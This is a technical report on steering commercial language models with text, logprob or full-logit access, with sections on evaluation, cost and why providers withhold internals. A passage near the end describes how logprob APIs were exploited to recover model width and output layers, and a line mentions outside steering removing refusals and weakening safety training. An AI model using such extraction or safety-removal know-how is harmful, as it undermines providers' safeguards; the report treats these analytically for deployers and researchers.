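The likelihood term corrects for the drafts coming from a different model than the base model. Without the threshold, the method provably approaches the base model's reward target as N grows. The correction can also reject good drafts. At the published settings, equivalent to $\beta = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.5, a draft with a reward of 0.9 scores 0.4, below the threshold, if the base model was $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less likely to write it than the draft model was. Geuter and colleagues give an example of a correct step that was rejected because the base model would have worded it differently.

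With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and 16 versions per step, the method generated 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-N with the large model. Accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms. Its answers had slightly more steps, so the time per answer fell by at most 28%.

Step 2 can't be done with text access alone. An interface that returns logprobs only for text its model generates isn't enough either, because the program needs them for text that another model wrote. An older method, reward-guided speculative decoding, has no likelihood term and accepts any draft whose reward is high enough, so it needs only text and a way to continue the answer. But in these tests it accepted 95% to 98% of the small model's drafts, and its accuracy was close to what the small model achieved with soft best-of-N.

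### What the loss of prefill removes

Every block-by-block method needs prefill, because the base model has to continue text that the program has chosen. The largest providers' newest models don't support prefill. With those models, a deployer can still choose among whole answers and rewrite finished ones, but can't run block-by-block selection as designed. The methods still work on open-weight models whose host accepts prefill.

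A program can put the unfinished reply in the prompt and ask the model to continue it. Sun and colleagues presumably did something similar, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat interface had no prefill, and their method still improved accuracy. But the model treats the text as something to respond to, so it may restart the sentence, rephrase it or comment on it. A reasoning model also reasons again at every request and may reach a decision that contradicts the part already written. The shop can test this by cutting 100 of the model's own replies in half, asking the model to continue each one, and counting how many continuations start where the text stops and keep the same decision.

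### Rewriting a finished answer

Rewriting can produce answers that the base model would almost never write, but a small local model may replace good text with worse text.

#### Aligner

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) trains a local model of 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters to correct an answer, given the question and the original answer. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators supplied the corrections for about 50,000 training examples. The model first learns to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them, so it learns to leave good text mostly alone. It works with any base model because it reads only text.

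The table shows the 7B version's reported gains over the unedited answers on two sets of safety questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Base model | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA, reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% | −1.2% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +30.3% | +69.4% | +42.1% | +2.0% |
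| Llama 2 70B Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% | +9.1% |

GPT-4's reliability barely changed, so the small model seems to have preserved most of the factual content in GPT-4's answers. Llama 2's answers became less helpful, which shows that a rewriter can also make a cautious model's answers worse. The 68.9% gain in helpfulness that the paper emphasizes is an average over tests of empathy and dialogue reasoning. The average gain in helpfulness on the safety questions was 21.9%.

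Asking the base model to criticise and revise its own answer is a simpler alternative that needs no local model. For GPT-4, self-criticism raised helpfulness more than Aligner did (26.6% compared with 17.5%) but raised harmlessness less (15.3% compared with 26.9%). These results are for base models from 2023. Today's models write much better answers, so a 7B rewriter has less room to improve them and could more easily make them worse.

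Rewriting also delays the reply. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Aligner can't produce its first token until the base model has finished. *Stream Aligner* (2025) instead corrects each sentence as it arrives and has the base model continue from the corrected text, which again requires the ability to continue a prefix.

#### Sketch-guided constrained decoding

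A local rewriter can also enforce a format that the provider doesn't support. In *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024), the base model answers freely, and Llama 2 7B rewrites this sketch under a grammar. The deployer can enforce the grammar by masking tokens because they have access to the 7B model's logits.

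In one test, the models had to extract facts from text using only names from a catalogue of 1.5 million entities and 857 relations. The table gives F1 scores on one of two datasets.

| Model writing the sketch | Sketch alone | Rewritten by the constrained 7B model | Same model, constrained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 52.4 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.8 | 45.1 | – |
| Claude | 26.8 | 42.5 | – |
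| Llama 2 70B | 29.4 | 43.6 | 55.8 |

The constrained 7B model scored only 29.4 without a sketch, so the rewriting preserved much of GPT-4's ability. But working without logits reduced performance. In the Llama 2 70B row, masking the large model's logits directly scored 12 points higher than passing its answer to a small model. On the other dataset, rewriting raised GPT-4's F1 score by only 2.5 points and lowered its precision from 42.4% to 38.7%, so a larger share of the extracted facts was wrong.

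#### Editing while the model writes

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation for Black-box Language Models via Score-based Progressive Editor*, edit each short block of text before the base model continues from it, so later text tends to follow the edited style. Their editor is a masked language model, which predicts a token from the words on both sides. It learns to replace tokens so that the text scores higher on resemblance to a target set of texts, with a penalty for repetition. A classifier's score can be added to this score. Like Stream Aligner, the method needs a base model that can continue from a given prefix.

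Mix and Match, a 2022 method, samples by repeatedly changing single tokens in a complete text, guided by several scoring models. Yu and colleagues build on this idea but replace the long search with a few passes of a trained editor. They compared methods for steering GPT-2 XL to write positive reviews from negative openings. The methods could use one classifier as a guide, and the team kept another for testing.

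| Method | Positive, by the guiding classifier | Positive, by the separate classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 81.8% | 61.8% | 123.8 |
| Mix and Match | 81.4% | 17.7% | 16.7 |
| Progressive editor | 64.3% | 41.0% | 12.8 |
| Progressive editor with the classifier | 84.6% | 63.6% | 12.6 |

DExperts used neither classifier, yet it scored 20 points lower on the separate classifier than on the guiding one, so the separate classifier is probably stricter. Mix and Match scored 64 points lower, which suggests that its edits raised the guiding classifier's score without making the text much more positive. Deployers should always test edited text with a classifier that wasn't used in the editing.

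The editor also worked with commercial models. When Yu and colleagues steered continuations of music reviews towards the style of camera reviews, GPT-4 rated the edited text more fluent than unsteered text from davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, in 70% of comparisons and less fluent in 27%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the editor worked best when combined with a plain instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to real camera reviews was 0.32 with both, 0.17 with the instruction alone and 0.08 with the editor alone.

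#### Edits that change the meaning

A score for style or format can rise while the content gets worse. A music review that turns into a camera review still scores well on Yu and colleagues' measure. Their editor can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, which limits how it can repair a sentence. If the shop used such an editor to remove "guaranteed" from "The refund is not guaranteed", the editor might produce "The refund is not possible", which changes an uncertain refund into a refusal.

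Grammars cause similar errors. Geng and colleagues give the example of a catalogue that lists the Louvre Museum under its English name. A model that has begun to write "Musée du Louvre" can't finish the name and may write "Musée d'Orsay" instead, which is valid but names another museum. Considering several partial outputs at once lets the program find the right entry. In a test where GPT-3.5 marked up sentence structure, rewriting its output raised the share of valid results from 76.9% to 81.5%, but the share that left out words from the original sentence rose from 2.3% to 16.2%.

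The shop can guard against this by comparing each edited reply with its draft. Ordinary software can check that amounts, dates and order numbers match, and a second model can read each version separately and state the decision it gives. If the decisions differ, the shop should discard the edit. It can then try another draft from best-of-N or send a reply written by staff.

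## Measuring whether steering worked and what it cost

Comparing each edited reply with its draft catches individual mistakes. To decide whether a steering method is worth using, the shop has to compare it with simpler alternatives on many customer messages. It first sets the baselines, then tries a range of steering strengths, measures the attribute, checks what else changed, and adds up the time and money spent.

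### Baselines and strengths

The shop needs one set of messages for tuning and another for the final test. It should run every method on the same base model with the same length limit, and compare each one with four baselines.

The unsteered model shows how often replies have the attribute without steering. Fan and colleagues excluded prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, so steering got no credit for them. A prompted model shows whether a plain instruction is enough, and its wording deserves as much tuning as the steering strength. Best-of-N with the same guide shows whether steering during generation works better than using the guide to choose among finished answers. Where the owner allows tuning, a fine-tuned model shows what the deployer gives up by not changing the weights.

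*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) is a good example of this design. It runs best-of-N, ARGS and GenARM on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and fine-tunes the same model with two preference methods, so differences between base models can't explain the results. It leaves token-level guidance out of its programming test, on the grounds that whether code works depends on the whole program.

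A published strength is a starting point for tuning. *LLMdoctor* (2026), a paper on token-level rewards, used ARGS with a weight of 1.5 in its main experiments but had to cut the weight to 0.4 when a small guide steered a larger model, because the text became incoherent. The shop could try zero and then seven strengths, each double the last, on its tuning messages. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, picks the strength on half of the instructions and reports results on the other half.

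### Scoring the attribute

The guide's own score is not a reliable measure of whether steering worked, because steering favours text that the guide overrates. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers from three base models to each of 1,319 GSM8K maths problems, then used a reward model to pick the best of N answers. As N grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the share of chosen answers that were correct peaked and then fell.

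A judge trained on the same labelled replies as the guide has a milder form of the same fault. The two probably make some of the same mistakes, and steering will push the model toward replies that both wrongly rate highly. The shop should train its judge on different examples, preferably labelled by different people. ConGenBench, the collection of tests that accompanies *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, includes more than one dataset for many attributes so that researchers can reserve one classifier for judging.

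An independent judge model still makes errors. Fan and colleagues had three people label 600 steered answers and compared their labels with the judge model's. Agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found several cases where the AxBench judge gave a score of zero for a concept the text plainly contained.

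Hand labels also let the shop correct its figures. If the judge flags 90% of replies that contain a promise, 5% of those that don't, and 8% of the steered replies, then the true rate of promises among the steered replies is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Most of the flags on steered replies are false alarms in this case, so when promises are rare, people should read the flagged replies before using them to compare two methods.

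The shop should report results by type of message, because an average can hide failures concentrated in one type. If angry customers make up a tenth of the traffic, a 2% overall rate of promises could mean that 20% of them receive promises and other customers receive none. The test also needs enough replies to catch rare failures. If none of 1,000 test replies contains a promise, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 30 promises a day at 10,000 replies a day.

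For graded attributes, methods can rank differently by win rate than by average score. Suppose a method beats the baseline by one point on 60% of prompts and loses by three points on the rest. Its win rate is 60%, but its average score is 0.6 points lower than the baseline's. The choice of measure also affects theoretical results. Earlier work found best-of-N suboptimal in expected reward, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that some of the proposed replacements are provably suboptimal in win rate.

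### Fluency, diversity, accuracy and distance

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate but is easy to misread. In the refund example, a model that always wrote "guaranteed" would have a perplexity of 2 at that step, because the word has a probability of 0.50. Ordinary sampling from the same four words gives 3.1, and a correct "pending" gives 20. The most likely word therefore gets the best score, while the unlikely words that steering is meant to produce get worse ones. Wang and colleagues note that people's word choices vary more in probability than the output of methods that always pick likely text. Perplexity is still useful for spotting gibberish, but people or a judge model should rate fluency on a sample of replies.

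To measure diversity, the program can write ten replies to the same message and compute how much each pair overlaps. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, did this with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. Their token-level guide scored 0.203, compared with 0.230 for ordinary sampling, so steering had not made the replies more alike. Random nonsense would score even lower, so a low score means little without a fluency rating.

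Task accuracy shows whether the model can still do its job. The shop could ask the model about return periods and opening hours and check the answers against its own records. A standard multiple-choice test is a weaker check because a token-level guide has only one chance to do damage in a one-letter answer, compared with 300 in a real reply.

KL divergence from the base model is easy to measure with full-logit access, because the program has both the steered and base distributions at each step. It can compute the divergence at each step, sum over the reply, and average over steered replies. With only text access, there is an upper bound for best-of-N but no figure for a rewriter. KL divergence also depends on how probabilities change, not on how harmful the replies are, so raising the chance of a disastrous reply from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats.

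### Reading a curve of control against quality

Each strength gives one point, with control on one axis and quality on the other. Suppose the shop gets these results:

| Method and strength | Replies without a promise | Replies that answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 95% |
| Prompted | 85% | 94% |
| Guide, weight 1 | 80% | 94% |
| Guide, weight 2 | 92% | 90% |
| Guide, weight 4 | 97% | 70% |
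| Steering vector, low strength | 70% | 93% |
| Steering vector, high strength | 93% | 78% |

The whole curve shows that the guide at weight 2 controls the model better than the prompt does and nearly as well as the high-strength vector, while answering 12 points more of the questions than the vector. If the guide were tested only at weight 1, prompting would seem better, since it matches the guide on quality at that weight and beats it on control. The high-strength vector would also seem to control the model better than the guide can.

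A fair comparison holds one measure fixed and compares the methods on the other. If the shop requires 90% of replies to answer the question, it compares the best control each method achieves at or above that rate. The methods' curves can cross, so a different method may be best if the shop lowers the requirement to 75%. The shop should also plot the guide combined with the prompt, because in practice it can use both together.

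The two columns don't reveal how many replies pass both tests. At weight 2 the figure could be anywhere from 82% to 90%, depending on whether the same replies fail. AxBench avoids this problem by scoring each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and taking the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer scoring 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer scoring 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33 despite a complete failure on one measure.

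### Counting time and money

Methods that draw the same number of samples can still use different numbers of tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares ordinary sampling with a method that splits the prompt into tokens in unusual ways, which makes the prompt longer. When the comparison holds the number of prompt tokens equal, ordinary sampling gives the best accuracy on a programming test.

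Waiting time also depends on more than the amount of computation. Best-of-N must wait for its slowest answer, and Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) give two more reasons why larger batches take longer in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. Some answers queue when the server is full, and generating more answers at once slows each step. The shop should therefore time requests under normal load and report the slowest 5% along with the median.

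Guides that run at every step delay every token. *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (2024) found that ARGS took 2.07 times as long as greedy decoding and used 2.02 times as much memory. Building the reward prediction into the base model cut the time to 1.03 times that of greedy decoding, with a similar average reward (4.69 compared with 4.79). *FastGuide* (2026) speeds up reward guidance for models that fill in many positions in parallel. It is an example of good reporting because it gives the guide's score, an outside judge's score and the seconds per answer, with best-of-4 as a baseline.

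#### One reply, three budgets

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 300, with no hidden reasoning. The base model generates 50 tokens per second, and a separate API request takes half a second. The API charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, with no discount for repeated input. The guide evaluates 20 candidates per step and doubles the time per token when it runs beside the base model. Without steering, the reply would take 6 seconds and cost $0.0025.

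| | Best-of-16 | Guide at each step | One call per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Full logits, on the shop's own server | Top 20 logprobs and prefill |
| Tokens generated | 4,800 | 300 | 300 |
| Guide evaluations | 16 whole replies | 6,000 prefixes | 6,000 prefixes |
| Round trips | 16, all at once | 1 | 300, one after another |
| Input tokens | 16,000 | 1,000 | 344,850 |
| Waiting time | 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 150 seconds |
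| API charge | $0.04 | None; the shop pays for its server | $0.35 |

The 6-second wait for best-of-16 is calculated for replies of equal length and instant scoring. If the longest of the 16 replies ran to 450 tokens, the customer would wait 9 seconds. The customer also sees nothing until the guide has chosen a reply, while the guide on the shop's own server can release words as they are generated. A 90% discount on repeated input would cut the charge in the last column to about $0.04. Hidden reasoning changes the first column most. With 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer, best-of-16 generates 36,800 tokens.

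Suppose the guide has a twentieth of the base model's parameters. Counting each base-model token as one unit of computation and excluding the prompt, best-of-16 takes 5,040 units, while using the guide at each step with 20 candidates takes 600. With 200 candidates, the guide would have to compute 60,000 scores, and the total would be 3,300 units. The fair comparison for the 20-candidate guide is therefore best-of-2 if computation is scarce, or best-of-16 or more if only the customer's waiting time matters.

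Best-of-N can also stop early. If 20% of replies pass, the shop can draw four and ask for another twelve only when all four fail, which happens 41% of the time. The chance of success stays at 97% and the average number of replies falls from 16 to 8.9, but the messages that need a second batch take longer. Jacobson and colleagues also make the second batch less likely when the first was slow, since a busy server will probably still be busy. In simulations, their method matched best-of-N's reward with a lower combined measure of answers generated and time taken.

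*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) also draws responses in two stages, but shifts budget from easy prompts to hard ones within a batch. It beat an even split of the same budget and stayed competitive with even splits of budgets 20% larger. Jacobson and colleagues point out that this doesn't help in a live chat, where each request arrives alone. The method then cannot shift budget between prompts, so it uses its full budget and takes twice as long.

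Schweisthal and colleagues choose N by estimating the true outcome at each N from logged replies, using one known outcome per prompt and some extra samples. Their cautious rule picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on improvement, or a single draw if no bound is above zero. The method needs only text access.

### Does deeper access give better control?

AxBench is the best-known comparison of steering methods across levels of access. In it, Gemma 2 models must follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into their answers. The scores are averages of the harmonic mean above, so the maximum is 2.

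| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Hidden states, through a trained edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | The weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Hidden states, with a fixed vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states, through one learned feature | 0.165 |

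A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break hidden states into many separate features. Prompting, which needs the least access, performed best. Fine-tuning did much better than the usual steering vectors, but LoReFT, which also edits hidden states, beat full fine-tuning. Among activation methods, the large gap is between edits trained for the task and vectors computed once from examples.

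AxBench tests only the insertion of concepts. The shop wants to keep something out of its replies, so the ranking may not apply to it. Some of the concepts are also odd. Fan and colleagues found one of them, "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", too specific to use.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrates sparse autoencoders. They matched features with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. But prompting also scored higher with these simpler labels, and it stayed ahead of the features. They didn't rerun LoRA, which might also have improved, so the result doesn't show that feature steering equals LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in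 production.

Later work mostly agrees that prompting is hard to beat, with exceptions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that activation steering still struggles to outperform it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Activation methods matched or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the finer two, while prompting held steady at all three. By analogy, a steering vector may be enough to make the shop's model sound cautious, but a rule about which refunds it may discuss probably belongs in the prompt.

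The clearest exception is in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), whose method did worse than prompting on AxBench but did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion on all three models tried. Some of the damage from steering seems avoidable. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that editing hidden states for only a short stretch, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the control and better preserves general abilities.

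*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* made a similar comparison in 2024, testing full-logit methods and prompting on the same models. On Mistral 7B Instruct, people rated the absence of toxicity in prompted text at 7.86 out of 10, against 7.35 for FUDGE and 7.48 for NeuroLogic, which scores each candidate token by generating a likely continuation. A person who attempted the same task scored 7.92. These gaps are small for a test with 50 prompts, but prompting also led on sentiment, topic and excitement, even though nobody had tuned the prompts.

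The results were different for rules about counts. When the rule required exactly two sentences, NeuroLogic complied every time, compared with 92% of the time for prompting. When it required exactly one sentence, NeuroLogic complied 50% of the time, compared with 88% for prompting. Neither method ever produced a text with exactly one noun.

#### Comparisons at equal computation

Studies that compare token-level guidance with best-of-N and fine-tuning usually report how much computation each method used but don't equalise it. Rashid and colleagues' 2024 comparison gives enough detail to estimate the results at an equal computing budget. Their guide scored ten candidates per token, and a separate reward model scored the finished answers. The estimate in the last column assumes that ordinary answers' scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Under that assumption, best-of-2, best-of-3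 and best-of-5 achieve 37%, 55% and 76% of best-of-10's gain.

| Task and base model | Ordinary sampling | Guide | DPO | Best-of-10 | Guide's total computation | Best-of-N at a similar budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 2.36 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 5.3 times ordinary | 1.6 (N = 5) |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.88 | −0.79 | 0.17 | 1.5 times | −0.8 (N = 2) |
| Instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.57 | 1.15 | About 2.8 times | 0.6 (N = 3) |

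At an equal budget, the guide's advantage on summaries would grow. It would roughly tie with best-of-2 on dialogue and still lose on instructions. Each average covers only 100 answers, with standard errors of up to about 0.3, so the dialogue result is a tie in any case. When GPT-4 compared the guide's answers directly with those from best-of-10, the results went in the same direction as the raw scores. GPT-4 preferred the guide's summaries 55% of the time, but the guide's dialogue only 36% of the time and its answers to instructions 29%, with some ties.

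Fine-tuning's place in this ranking varies. DPO did worse than the guide on two of the three tasks, while PPO matched the guide on summaries, with a score of 2.41. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites work in which best-of-N performs about as well as reinforcement learning. A tuned model also needs no extra compute to generate a reply, so the training compute is spread over more replies as usage grows, whereas best-of-N multiplies the compute for every reply by the same factor.

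Two results from 2025 and 2026 compare methods on more equal terms. GGRO reads all the logits but only tied with best-of-64 on helpfulness, in similar time. Adaptive Blockwise Search uses only text and prefill, and it nearly always beat best-of-30 at the same budget. Neither result suggests that reading the logits helps much with a broad goal such as helpfulness.

Deeper access has given better control in narrower cases, such as restricting extracted facts to a catalogue of names or removing refusals from a model hardened against tampering. For tone, topic and general helpfulness, the evidence so far supports only the claim that deeper access can reduce the compute needed for control, and that depends on the guide being small compared with the base model.

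## Why providers withhold internal access, and what a deployer can do about it

A commercial provider's servers already compute every logit and hidden state that the shop's guide could use, but providers have been reducing access to them. Providers have stated some of their reasons, and outsiders have inferred others.

### What logits reveal about a model

A model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state by the output layer's matrix, $W$. The length of that hidden state, called the hidden width, is much smaller than the number of logits. Suppose a tiny model had a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of only the four words in the refund example. Every set of four logits would be a weighted sum of the two columns of $W$, so once an outsider had two sets that weren't multiples of each other, every later set would be a weighted sum of those two. In a model with a hidden width of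 16,384, this happens after 16,384 sets, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. An outsider who collects enough full sets of logits can therefore work out the hidden width.

A model's width usually rises with its total number of parameters, which many companies keep secret. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or design, citing competition and safety in its technical report.

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that commercial APIs leaked information about a model's width and output layer. With OpenAI's permission, they found the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and recovered both output layers for under $20, up to a change of coordinates. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figure but asked them not to publish it.

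An output layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 3.1 405B, it has about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that similar data can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at 4,600 to 4,650. They lowered their estimate to about 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty responses would inflate the count. From other models of that width, they guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token. Both steps are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because the actual figures are unpublished.

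Finlayson and colleagues also argued that the leak helps customers. The set of logits a model can produce depends on $W$, so it acts as a signature for the model. If a model's logits change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the logits no longer fit, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. Because customers like the shop could use this test to detect an unannounced switch, Finlayson and colleagues recommended that providers leave the access in place.

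The researchers who found the leak say they notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google then limited requests that combined logprobs with token biases, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered biases, so its models weren't vulnerable. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a developer noticed that OpenAI's biases no longer affected the returned logprobs, but that the API now showed 20 alternatives instead of 5. OpenAI evidently considered 20 acceptable once customers couldn't use biases to uncover the rest. The leak explains the 2024 restriction, but not why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 returned no logprobs at all.

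In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 logprobs from a single request to identify a model's number format, and found that GPT-4o used a more compact one than GPT-4. *What do your logits know?* (2026) raises a privacy concern by showing that classifiers trained on the top 20 logits could predict details the prompt hadn't asked about, with better-than-chance accuracy from as few as 100 examples. These findings give providers some reason to remove even short lists of logprobs, but no provider has cited them.

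Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that closing the leak by removing token biases would also hurt legitimate uses, such as FUDGE, proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning. They suggested that providers instead let deployers list tokens to ban. The shop could then still ban "guaranteed", but couldn't make it only slightly less likely.

### Copying a model through its outputs

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another. Logprobs make this more efficient. For example, one request with logprobs shows that "pending" has a probability of 0.05 after "The refund is". The student's developer would need about 475 replies to estimate that probability from text alone with a standard error of one percentage point.

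The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy of a model may have the original's abilities without its safety measures, and so could help people cause harm. The Forum notes that authorised distillation can use probabilities or hidden states, while unauthorised copiers often have only the model's outputs. It describes the model's written reasoning as a prime target for copiers and says companies typically hide the full version.

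In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They also said the Chinese government probably knew.

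China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

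Evidence also comes from outside the two governments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. Distillation is not illegal, but the US agencies say these campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use.

If the accusations are true, withholding logprobs did not prevent copying. Claude models have never returned logprobs, yet the agencies list many of them among the sources. They say Moonshot AI used one of these, Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi-K3, although Anthropic also hides that model's raw reasoning. Withholding logprobs may still make copying slower or less accurate. Preventing copying better explains why providers hide reasoning, because the Forum says reasoning is what copiers want most. Anthropic has a refusal category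 called "reasoning_extraction", and since September 24 it has charged for refusals in that category that arrive before any output.

Defences against copying can also affect honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and to watch for unusually heavy use by new accounts. The Frontier Model Forum says copying is difficult to detect because the same methods have benign uses. A shop that opened an account and generated thousands of replies to train its guide might look suspicious. If the provider altered those replies, the shop would train on bad data without knowing it. To check for this, the shop can compare the quality of a sample of its training replies with what its live service produces.

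### Reasons that outsiders infer

The cost of sending full logits is probably part of the reason APIs omit them, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested. But a list of 20 token IDs and their scores needs only about 160 bytes per generated token, or 48 kilobytes for a 300-token reply, so data transfer costs can't explain why a provider withholds a list that short.

Offering access to hidden states or running customer-supplied guides raises different problems. A guide running on the provider's server would need its own computation and memory, and could slow the other replies in a batch. The provider would also have to stop one customer's code from reading another's data. These problems could justify a higher price or a separate service, but they don't make access impossible.

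Withholding internal access also leaves providers freer to change their models. If customers built guides on a model's hidden states, any change to its layers could break those guides. A text-only interface hides such changes. Even a new tokenizer can disrupt customers who steer individual tokens. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5's did. If Anthropic had offered token biases, customers would have had to rebuild their lists.

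Outside steering can also weaken a model's safety training, so a provider that allows it has less control over what its model will do.

### Steering that only the provider can do

Providers themselves intervene during decoding. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a text watermark in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and in November it extended the watermark to Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's stated reason is that the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. About 190 organisations have signed the related code of practice.

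In a simplified version of such a watermark, the server uses a number between 0 and 1 to choose the next word in the refund example. A number below 0.50 selects "guaranteed", 0.50 to 0.80 selects "possible", 0.80 to 0.95 selects "denied", and anything higher selects "pending". The server computes this number from a secret key and the last few words instead of drawing it at random. Across many different texts, the four words still appear in their original proportions, but someone with the key can check whether a text follows the computed numbers more closely than expected by chance.

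Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a more elaborate watermarking method from Google DeepMind. It marks the reply without steering its content, so it would not make the shop's model promise fewer refunds. It works best on long texts with many interchangeable words, and poorly on code or factual questions with only one right answer.

A customer can't add this watermark from outside, because it requires control over the choice of every token. Anthropic applies it to the model itself, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and says the effect on speed is negligible. Intervening at every token is therefore practical for providers when one simple rule serves all customers, which takes much less computation than running a separate guide for each.

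The watermark may also be one reason Anthropic removed sampling settings from some models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, non-default settings can make the watermark unreliable on six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 reject those settings, so they don't have this problem. Fixed settings help the watermark, but that doesn't prove Anthropic removed the settings for this reason, and Opus 4.7 lost them four months before the announcement.

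The watermark could interact with two of the shop's text-only methods, best-of-N and local rewriting. In the simplified version, the same prompt would always produce the same first word, which would defeat best-of-N. Anthropic found no effect on creativity or readability, but that finding is about the quality of single answers, so the shop should directly measure the variety among 16 answers to one message. A local rewriter can remove the watermark if it changes every word. Anthropic tells companies that build products on Claude to assess their own duties under the Act.

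### The argument over access for audits

Restrictions also limit what outsiders can learn about a model. Hsiao tested stated confidence scores on up to 18 models, but could compare them with logprobs on only four leading commercial ones, all from the GPT family. Stated confidence did better on subjective tasks with the newer GPT models, so losing logprobs may matter less than it once did, though stated confidence can't replace studying why a model behaves as it does.

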